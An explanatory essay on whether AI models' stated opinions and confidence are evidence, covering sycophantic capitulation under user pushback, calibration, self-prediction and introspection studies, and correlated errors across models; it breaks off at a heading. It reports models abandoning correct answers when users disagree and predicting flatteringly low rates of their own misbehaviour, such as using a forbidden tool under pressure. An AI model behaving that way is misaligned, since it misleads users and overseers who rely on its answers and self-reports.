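Raters may well reward agreement, but that can't fully explain capitulation, because in most of the models it began before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added text containing instructions. The K2-Horizon 3.7B model capitulated from its first published checkpoint. Apertus 8B fits the rater explanation better, since its capitulation stayed low until post-training began and then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Between the start of post-training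 and release, capitulation typically changed by 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

Post-training had much more influence on which questions a model yields on. Hermes-3 and Meta's own chat model both started from Llama 3.1 8B. In the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model. Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions a finished model would yield on most, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Where they could compare models with a common origin, adding data from a late checkpoint of the same model removed 85–98% of the remaining error on moral stories when the user stated an opposing opinion, while data from a related model with the same starting point removed at most 44%.

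So a low average score for sycophancy doesn't show that a model will stick to its answer on AI preparedness, and testing a closely related model is a poor substitute for testing the model itself. The experiment used two-choice moral and factual questions, not political ones, and covered only open models. The developers changed data and training methods at the same time, so the study can locate a change in training but can't determine which of them caused it.

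### "The model has no view of its own"

Many people dismiss polls of models because they think a model only reproduces its training, its instructions and the wishes of whoever is asking. The usual reply is that people also learn their politics from parents, schools and newspapers, and adjust what they say to their listeners. On this view, someone can hold an opinion even if they were taught it.

I think that the reply is right about origins, but it doesn't rescue the polls.

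## What models know about their own reliability

A model's second-hand opinion could still be useful if the model could tell people how far to trust it. A pollster who has just received "(B) No" to the running question can ask for three kinds of self-report:

- *Confidence:* "How likely is it that your answer is correct?"
- *Self-prediction:* "Would you also treat society as unprepared if you drafted a ministry's emergency plan?"
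- *Reasons:* "Why did you answer 'No'?"

Reported reasons are the hardest to check, because researchers first have to find out what produced the answer.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers.

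The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

Here c_i is the stated probability, z_i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model makes ten forecasts at 0.8 and six of the events happen. Its score is

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28

Forecasts of 0.6 would have scored (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which the model was overconfident. Always forecasting 0.5, which requires no knowledge, would have scored 0.25, which is still better than the overconfident forecasts.

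Good calibration isn't enough to make confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example that gives 0.6 every time has this problem. Another model might give 0.8 to five of the events, four of which happen, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which happen. It would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would score 0.20 because its probabilities separate likelier events from less likely ones.

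A model's statement "I am 80% confident that society is unprepared" can't be scored against an outcome, because no observation will ever settle the question as worded. A researcher could score it against the majority view of experts instead, but the score would then measure how well the model predicts experts. Researchers can score answers to versions of the question that can be settled, but a good score on those wouldn't show that the model's confidence in the overall verdict is justified.

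The Brier score can reveal contradictory probabilities even when the outcome is unknown, provided that "prepared" has one fixed meaning. Suppose a model gives 80% to "society is unprepared" in one conversation and 60% to "society is prepared" in another. The squared gaps between these probabilities and the outcome add up to 0.40 if society is unprepared and 0.80 if it is prepared. Answers of 60% and 40% would have given lower, and therefore better, totals in both cases, at 0.32 and 0.72. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models separately how confident they were in each of four possible answers, a design that could expose such contradictions. Two probabilities that add up to 100% pass this check but can still be badly wrong.

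### Confidence on questions that have answers

In an influential early study, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether its own proposed answer was true and read the probability of the token "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), this probability was fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model was better at predicting which questions it would get right than another model trained to make the same predictions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes those results as mixed but generally positive.

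Chatbot users see statements of confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", rather than token probabilities. These statements are especially unreliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. An easy test can hide this overconfidence. A model that always states 95% confidence is off by 5 percentage points if it gets 90% of the questions right, but by 65 points if it gets 30% right. Good calibration on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones.

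A model's stated confidence can be informative even when it is poorly calibrated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities, but the researchers had corrected only the token probabilities. When they corrected the stated confidence as well, its error fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. For example, if a model is right 65% of the time when it says 90%, the correction changes 90% to 65%. The corrected confidence also helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers took token probabilities into account. But this correction requires similar questions with known answers, which don't exist for the overall verdict on preparedness.

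A model's stated confidence also depends on how someone asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was not robust to changes in the request, such as asking for a number between 0 and 10 instead of between 0 and 1, though larger models were steadier. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a stated score as "one noisy observation".

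Asking "Are you sure?" may not help much either. In the conversations that *Not One Belief* studied, the probability of "True" hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the model with a rival answer. Merely repeating a question adds no evidence, so the probability should not change much in that case. The stated confidence did change, but mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and because the conversation got longer.

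A model should decline to answer a question that can't be answered, but even one with well-calibrated confidence may not. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that a model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. For example, it might give an answer it rates as 30% likely when it could have said that it didn't know. As in Opper's polls, a model may also state a percentage just because the question offers no way to decline, so the percentage doesn't show that the model has any basis for it.

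### Do models know how they behave?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made the most thorough test of self-prediction so far. They ran nine behavioural tests on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they tested both with and without reasoning. Topics included demographic bias, lying under pressure, blackmail and tool misuse.

In the sycophancy test, a model answered exam questions from many subjects, and a user then insisted that a different option was correct. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject, then asked it to predict those rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates shows how well the model can predict in which subjects it abandons correct answers most often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which counts as a correlation of zero because the predictions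 don't vary.

Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of predicting behaviour. These are the average correlations for nine of them:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself directly | 0.04 |
| The model weighs the values that conflict in the situation | 0.09 |
| The model says in which of two situations it would do it more | 0.22 |
| The model sees its own results in similar situations | 0.19 |
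| Claude Sonnet 4 sees the same results | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models see the questions and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The model's direct descriptions of itself were almost worthless. Showing it the exact questions helped, but it did no better when predicting its own behaviour than when predicting that of AI agents in general. Its predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but little knowledge of their own peculiarities.

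In some tests, models behaved so similarly that there was little for each to know about itself in particular. For example, models largely find the same exam subjects hard, so only about 4% of the predictable variation in accuracy was specific to a model. But models differed a lot on the tests of bias and of an airline agent's conduct, and still predicted their own behaviour poorly. They may have a little self-knowledge, because predictions based on the exact questions explained slightly more than other models' behaviour could (a correlation of 0.12 after accounting for that behaviour).

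The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Direct self-reports averaged 19 points below the measured rates across the tests, and 42 points below on PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will use a forbidden tool. Naming the model raised predictions of how often it would answer exam questions correctly.

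These averages leave out nine combinations of model and test in which the model never misbehaved, most of them involving Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5. The omission makes sense because a correlation can't be calculated when behavior doesn't vary, but a model that said "I would never do that" would have been right in those cases. Such denials are uninformative because models that do misbehave make them too, but the study doesn't show that they are usually false.

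The larger models' self-reports were not clearly better than those of the smaller models. On the four tests suited to the comparison, their correlations were 0.02 higher, with an uncertainty range from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

From a description alone, models could hardly predict which exam subjects they would do well in (0.06). Their predictions were better when the models were given the questions (0.43), but the average accuracy of other models was a much better predictor (0.83). Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is good at emergency planning would learn more from other models' results on such questions than from asking the chatbot.

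### A questionnaire written for models

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model knows when it is more likely to behave in a certain way. Researchers can also use self-reports to compare models, for instance to find the most cautious one. Earlier studies often used personality questionnaires written for people, which could explain the studies' poor results.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them.

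Across the 25 models, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (uncertainty range −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings explains only part of this, since correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were possible despite it. The result for guardedness (−0.14) is the most informative, because people rated that trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

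Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though this is uncertain with only 25 models. Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The models described themselves very consistently. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every group of items, which makes the questionnaire excellent by the usual internal checks. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three AI judges but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so someone who used other models as judges would also have been too optimistic. That difference is barely significant, though, and could be due to chance.

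The questionnaire may have led models to answer differently than they do in conversation. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario and offered four courses of action. The models' ranking on these items was essentially unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same traits (a correlation of −0.07). This weakens the conclusion that models lack self-knowledge in general, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to predict behaviour from a questionnaire.

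### Predicting one's own short answers

Binder and colleagues got better results with much simpler predictions. For example, they asked a model which country it would name next in a list, and what the second letter of its answer would be. Without special training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour.

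On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples barely improved one model's predictions of the other. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

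This is good evidence that a trained model can use information about its own short answers that another model can't learn from thousands of examples, but it doesn't show that the model monitors its own thinking. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally work out its answer and then read off the second letter. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more mundane explanation, that two models may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself without either introspecting. Reversing the roles doesn't rule this out, because each model's own habits might be the easiest for it to learn.

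Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior also disappeared on tasks closer to what pollsters care about. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to pushback, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting whether Llama would.

Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models. The models learned to predict some of their behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it. The researchers suggest that short answers are easier to predict because a model can compute a single answer while it processes the question, whereas a tendency that shows up over hundreds of tasks isn't present in any one computation.

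If this is right, a model might learn to predict that it would answer "No" to the running question, but predicting whether it would treat society as unprepared across many budgets, plans and memos would be much harder. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports better results for current models, finding that leading ones have privileged access to their own policies without special training. It also reports that this ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks, so a good result on one task wouldn't show that a model can predict its own policy advice.

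### Noticing an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. He recorded Claude's activations for a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for "dust". He then told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

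Lindsey tried many injection strengths and places in the network. At the best strength and place, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models he tested never claimed to detect one. In some failures the concept appeared in the denial, as when Claude wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

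The design is stronger than asking a model about itself, because the researcher knows what changed and the conversation doesn't contain the answer. It shows that a change inside the model can cause a correct report about that change. But Lindsey calls this ability to report changes highly unreliable, writes that failures remain the norm, and warns that the model's descriptions of what an injected thought feels like may be invented.

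Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected something in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on where they injected the concept, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Its wrong guesses were "apple" 75% of the time. This suggests that the model detected an anomaly without identifying it. Injections also made it answer yes to strange questions. In one setting, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, though it reported an injected thought more often.

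Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models were noticing a change to their activations or just an unusual situation. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Both models still failed to distinguish the two cases when they could answer that the prompt had been manipulated. The experiment couldn't include the Claude models Lindsey tested, and Singh and colleagues accept that models could probably learn the distinction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which light additional training raised the detection of injections to as much as 95.5%, but a model trained this way may have learned only that one task.

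None of these experiments concerns opinions about the world. Even a model that detected every injected thought might be unable to determine whether its "No" came from evidence about regulators or from a reward during post-training.

### Reported reasons

A model asked why it answered "No" will usually give sensible reasons, such as slow regulators or weak safety nets. These may be good reasons for the answer without having produced it. Lindsey mentions that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. Singh and colleagues cite a classic 1977 review of evidence that people, too, often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

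One of Lindsey's experiments shows one way a model's account of itself can be wrong. He inserted the word "bread" where it made no sense in Claude's reply, then asked Claude about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So its account depended on its earlier internal state, which is some evidence of introspection. But the account was false, since Lindsey had put the word there.

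For the preparedness question, a pollster can run a simpler check by comparing the model's explanations when the answer options are listed in different orders. In the invented example from earlier, the model answered "No" 40 percentage points more often when "No" came first. If its explanations mention only regulators and safety nets in both orders, they leave out something that affected the answer. The pollster can still judge the arguments on their merits, but shouldn't report them as the cause of the answer.

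### What "80% confident" can mean

The statement "I am 80% confident that society is unprepared" could mean at least five things:

- *Repetition:* the model would give the same answer in about 80% of new conversations, which describes the model and not society.
- *Agreement:* about 80% of informed people would call society unprepared. A survey could check this.
- *Standards:* society would fail about 80% of the reasonable standards for preparedness. The model would have to list the standards, and people could then argue about the list and test society against each one.
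- *Risk:* there is an 80% chance that society falls short of one particular standard. If being prepared means having at least a 95% chance of keeping losses below some limit, the model is giving a probability about a probability. It would be more useful to ask for the chance of staying below that limit.
- *Manner of speaking:* the model is using "80%" as people often do, to mean "fairly sure".

The sentence alone doesn't show which of these applies. Asking the model what it meant may produce a useful definition for the next question, but the answer is another self-report, so it is weak evidence of where the 80% came from. Unless the model specifies a standard and has a record on similar questions, I would read the sentence as "probably not prepared" and ignore the number.

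## What agreement among models shows

A pollster who can't trust one model's stated confidence can check whether many models agree. On 6 November 2026, Kauk did this with 241 models from 33 developers, though his question was about extinction rather than preparedness. Using the exact wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, he asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers. Each model returned a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. The calls cost about $35 in total.

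| | 241 models (default settings) | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because each model's figure is an average of five runs while each researcher answered once. The study's run-to-run correlation implies that the models' single answers would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. The researchers also answered three years earlier and may have changed their minds since.

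The researchers' answers may be unreliable too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the full survey of 2,778 researchers, warns against treating such predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. Question wording also affected the researchers' answers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50% chance only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Some of the spread among the researchers is probably noise of this kind.

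More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at an input price of $0.03 per million tokens to 13.2% at $16. More reasoning hardly changed the estimate, but the upper end of the 90% interval was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning than at the medium setting. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released later. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

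Kauk thinks these answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. He searched the models' explanations for words such as "survey", "experts" and "researchers", and 18% contained at least one. This count is crude because it includes passing mentions of researchers and can miss models that repeat a poll without citing it. Kauk used only one English prompt and one interface. The models may also have seen the question and published answers to it in training. Their median answer matches neither the median nor the mean of this survey, so they probably aren't just repeating its headline figure, but they could still be repeating a blend of many published estimates.

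### From agreement to truth

Suppose that a similar poll found nearly all models answering "No" to the running question. A headline about it would invite this argument:

1. Many models answer that society is unprepared.
2. Each model is more likely to be right than wrong on such questions.
3. The models make their mistakes independently.
4. Therefore, society is probably unprepared.

The first premise depends on the format of the poll and on what "prepared" means. The second is untested, because nobody has established the answers to a large set of preparedness questions and scored the models against them. It matters a great deal, because if advisers are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

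If the second and third premises are true, the argument is very strong. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply to people who consult several models. Suppose that K independent advisers are each right with probability p, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If all of them give the same answer, the probability that it is right is

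p^K / (p^K + (1 − p)^K)

Ten advisers who are each right only 60% of the time would then be right 98% of the time when they all agree.

Independent advisers would rarely all agree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Among 241 such advisers, about 24 would dissent on average. Near-unanimity on a hard question is therefore a reason to doubt that the advisers are independent, unless the question was easier than it looked. Users also can't tell from unanimity alone whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong, and shared errors make it more common for everyone to be wrong.

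Models can be independent and still give the same answer. Two good thermometers agree because they measure the same temperature, and their agreement is a problem only if both read two degrees too high. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) therefore distinguishes weakly correlated errors from spread among the estimates. If the true value is 50, guesses of 60, 80 and 100 are well spread, but they are all too high, so averaging them won't remove their shared error.

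### Counting independent voices

Statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as a smaller number of voices. Let each of n models have an error with variance σ², and let the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so it is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

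n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes/no votes. With illustrative ρ values of 0.1 and 0.5, Kauk's 241 models are equivalent to about 10 and 2 independent votes, respectively. Kauk's data can't supply the actual value of ρ, because measuring how errors correlate requires questions with known answers, and the run-to-run correlation he reports measures something else.

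As the number of models n grows, the panel's effective size n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calls a ceiling. At ρ = 0.5, a million models would count as no more than two independent ones.

The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated. But Kauk's sample averages seven models per developer, so it must include many closely related models, which probably share more errors than unrelated ones do. A large n_eff also does not rule out a bias that all the models share.

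### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. In the first set, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

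Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement among models, because exam writers try to make at least one wrong option tempting, and people fall for the same ones. Part of the overlap therefore comes from the questions rather than the models. This matters less for judging whether a majority vote can be trusted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user who doesn't know the law can't tell which one.

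These agreement rates can't go into the formula, which needs a correlation of errors. Kohli (2026) measured one in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by having nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items already had answers from 100 people, and the most common one counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

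Kohli also found that agreement among models can still be informative. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above the 72% for the majority vote overall but far below the 99.99% expected if the models were independent. Some of the "errors" are debatable because the human annotators disagreed on many of the items. Kohli deliberately included items with low, medium and high disagreement.

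Forecasts come closer to Kauk's question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro, who describes the models as a single oracle with noise, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

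Part of the 0.77 correlation reflects events that nobody could foresee, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had been misled. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of that bias in place. The models were also less accurate than the site's human crowd, with Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18 compared with 0.084, though people could update their forecasts as news came in.

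Newer forecasting tests give similar results, with one exception. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted 104 football matches. Their probabilities correlated at 0.943, and averaging them improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. The models did not necessarily agree because they shared errors, since all seven may have known which team was stronger, but a reader who saw all seven forecasts learned little more than a reader who saw one. The exception is *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the most accurate combinations of models on Metaculus questions. The best combinations used accurate models whose forecasts were less alike, and Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because it differed from the other leading models. A second model can therefore add information if it tends to forecast differently from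 the first.

The shared error can be very large for numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions requiring a rough numerical estimate. Errors in single answers from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 such answers were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, which suggests that using models from several companies doesn't guarantee independence. The models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning modes. The researchers could not identify the cause of the shared errors, which might lie in similar training text or in the questions themselves.

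### The same ideas in different models

Models that agree on "No" may also give the same reasons for it, which makes their agreement look more carefully thought out. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They then used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight different models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

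There is no correct metaphor, so better knowledge can't explain why models converge on the same one. If they converge this strongly without a correct answer, their similar arguments about slow regulators could also come from shared tendencies.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Jiang and colleagues now write in their revised paper that this reference is not a matched baseline. In the reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. People's answers to the same requests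 may also be alike, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity, but nobody has measured how alike they would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the convergence depends on the request. When they asked 15 newer models for startling metaphors, or for something other than what most models would write, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. More answers became unclassifiable, so the true change is uncertain. Kauk used a single prompt, and the agreement behind his 10% figure might also weaken with other prompts.

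### How four models "agreed" on 20%

Kauk's models at least answered separately, whereas models on AI Roundtable can read one another's answers and then revise their own. In Opper's *Should we be worried about artificial superintelligence becoming a dominant "species"*, four models estimated how likely a superintelligent AI was to dominate and oppress humans. The published result is a 20% chance, with the note "All 4 models agreed".

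Only Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its number, from 15% to 20%. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 started at 20% and stayed there. Claude Opus 4 kept its range of 15–25%, explaining that a range was more honest than a single figure, and Opper counted this as agreement with 20%. The models' estimates were also for different claims. Grok's covered the next 50 to 100 years, assuming no major breakthrough in making AI safe. GPT-5.4's covered this century, and Claude assumed that current trends would roughly continue. The consensus therefore came partly from the discussion and partly from the summary.

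Gemini cited GPT-5.4's argument that AI could take control gradually, without a dramatic takeover, as a reason for its higher estimate. That could be a good reason, because it means more outcomes count as AI taking control. But Gemini's new figure also exactly matched the one two other models had already given. To test whether the arguments or the figure had more influence, someone could show Gemini the same arguments alongside an estimate of 10%. If Gemini's estimate then fell, the figure would have had more influence.

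The models also treated their agreement as evidence. Claude wrote that the convergence "suggests this isn't an arbitrary number", and Grok called the others' arguments corroborative. Neither reply mentioned that the models might have learned similar numbers from the same texts, although Grok noted that Gemini had drawn on experts' published estimates. Treating the final answers as four independent estimates would count the first-round estimates again each time another model deferred to them.

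This debate has no known right answer, but Fortuna and Bertalanič ran three-round debates on questions that have one. The debates reduced the spread within teams of models by 93% and barely changed the error that all of a model's answers shared, so the teams looked far more certain but were hardly more accurate. In a second set of experiments, models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much as models that debated.

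### Could better models simply know better?

Convergence among AI models could come from greater accuracy, just as good doctors agree more often than bad ones because they more often find the right diagnosis. Kauk raises a version of this possibility, in which newer models know more about what they can do and base their estimates partly on that. Closer agreement among newer models and higher estimates from more expensive ones would fit this explanation, but they would also fit if newer models share more training data, including published estimates, or if their developers use similar post-training methods.

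Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors. This counts against the simplest version of the reply, since better judgement should make models converge on right answers, not on the same wrong ones. But the finding isn't decisive. If an answer key contains mistakes, the best models will give the same correct answer and the researchers will record it as a shared error. The questions that good models still get wrong may also be those with the most plausible wrong options.

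Forecasts would give a cleaner test. A researcher could ask older and newer models, without web access, about several hundred events for which people published forecasts before the models' training ended, but whose outcomes came afterwards. If the models' judgement is improving, the newer models' answers should be closer both to one another and to the outcomes, including where the published forecasts were wrong. If the models mostly repeat what they have read, their answers will cluster around the published forecasts and be wrong when those are wrong. The test would need many events that the forecasters got wrong, because a model that copies good forecasters will appear to have good judgement most of the time.

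Kauk proposes testing this more directly by withholding published estimates of AI risk from a model's training. If the model still answered about 10%, repetition of those estimates couldn't be the whole explanation. Only a developer could run this test, and they would have to find every article and forum post that mentions the figures.

An easier check, which needs no training, is to ask the same 241 models, in the same format, about dangers for which nobody has published a probability. If the answers again gathered near 10%, that figure would look like a habit of answering rather than an estimate of a particular risk. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar habit in all 15 of their models, which overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers drifted towards about a million. Kauk asked about only one danger, so his data can't show whether models' probability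 estimates drift towards 10% in the same way.

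## When a model's opinion is evidence about the world

A model's answer is evidence about the world only if it would probably have been different had the world been different. For example, if models put every danger at about 10%, their 10% estimate for human extinction would not be evidence of the actual risk, even if the true figure happened to be 10%.

Bayes' rule turns this test into arithmetic. For a claim H and an answer A,

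P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)]

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after hearing the answer. The right side is the odds before hearing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the answer if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose someone has fixed a standard for "prepared" and thinks society is equally likely to meet it or fall short. A model then answers "No" to the running question. In this invented example, it would give that answer with probability 0.95 if society were unprepared and 0.90 if society were prepared. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so their probability that society is unprepared should rise from 50% to about 51%.

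The probability of a "No" in a prepared society is set as high as 0.90 because prepared societies also have auditors, opposition politicians and campaigners whose warnings end up in training text. A "Yes" would be more informative. It is improbable either way, but twice as probable in a prepared society (0.10 against 0.05), so it would raise the belief that society is prepared from 50% to 67%.

Now suppose the same person asks, "Does this country's law let an agency order a developer to withdraw an AI model?" The model would answer "Yes" with probability 0.90 if the law does and 0.15 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a "Yes" raises the person's belief that it does from 50% to about 86%. Someone who started at 10% would reach only 40%, so even a fairly good answer may need checking.

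For the legal question, a researcher can measure both probabilities by asking the model about 100 countries whose laws a lawyer has read and counting its answers. Nobody has a comparable list of societies known to be prepared for advanced AI. A researcher could describe invented countries to the model, but this would only show whether it responds to the description, not whether it learned accurate information about real countries in training.

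### Records on questions that reality has settled

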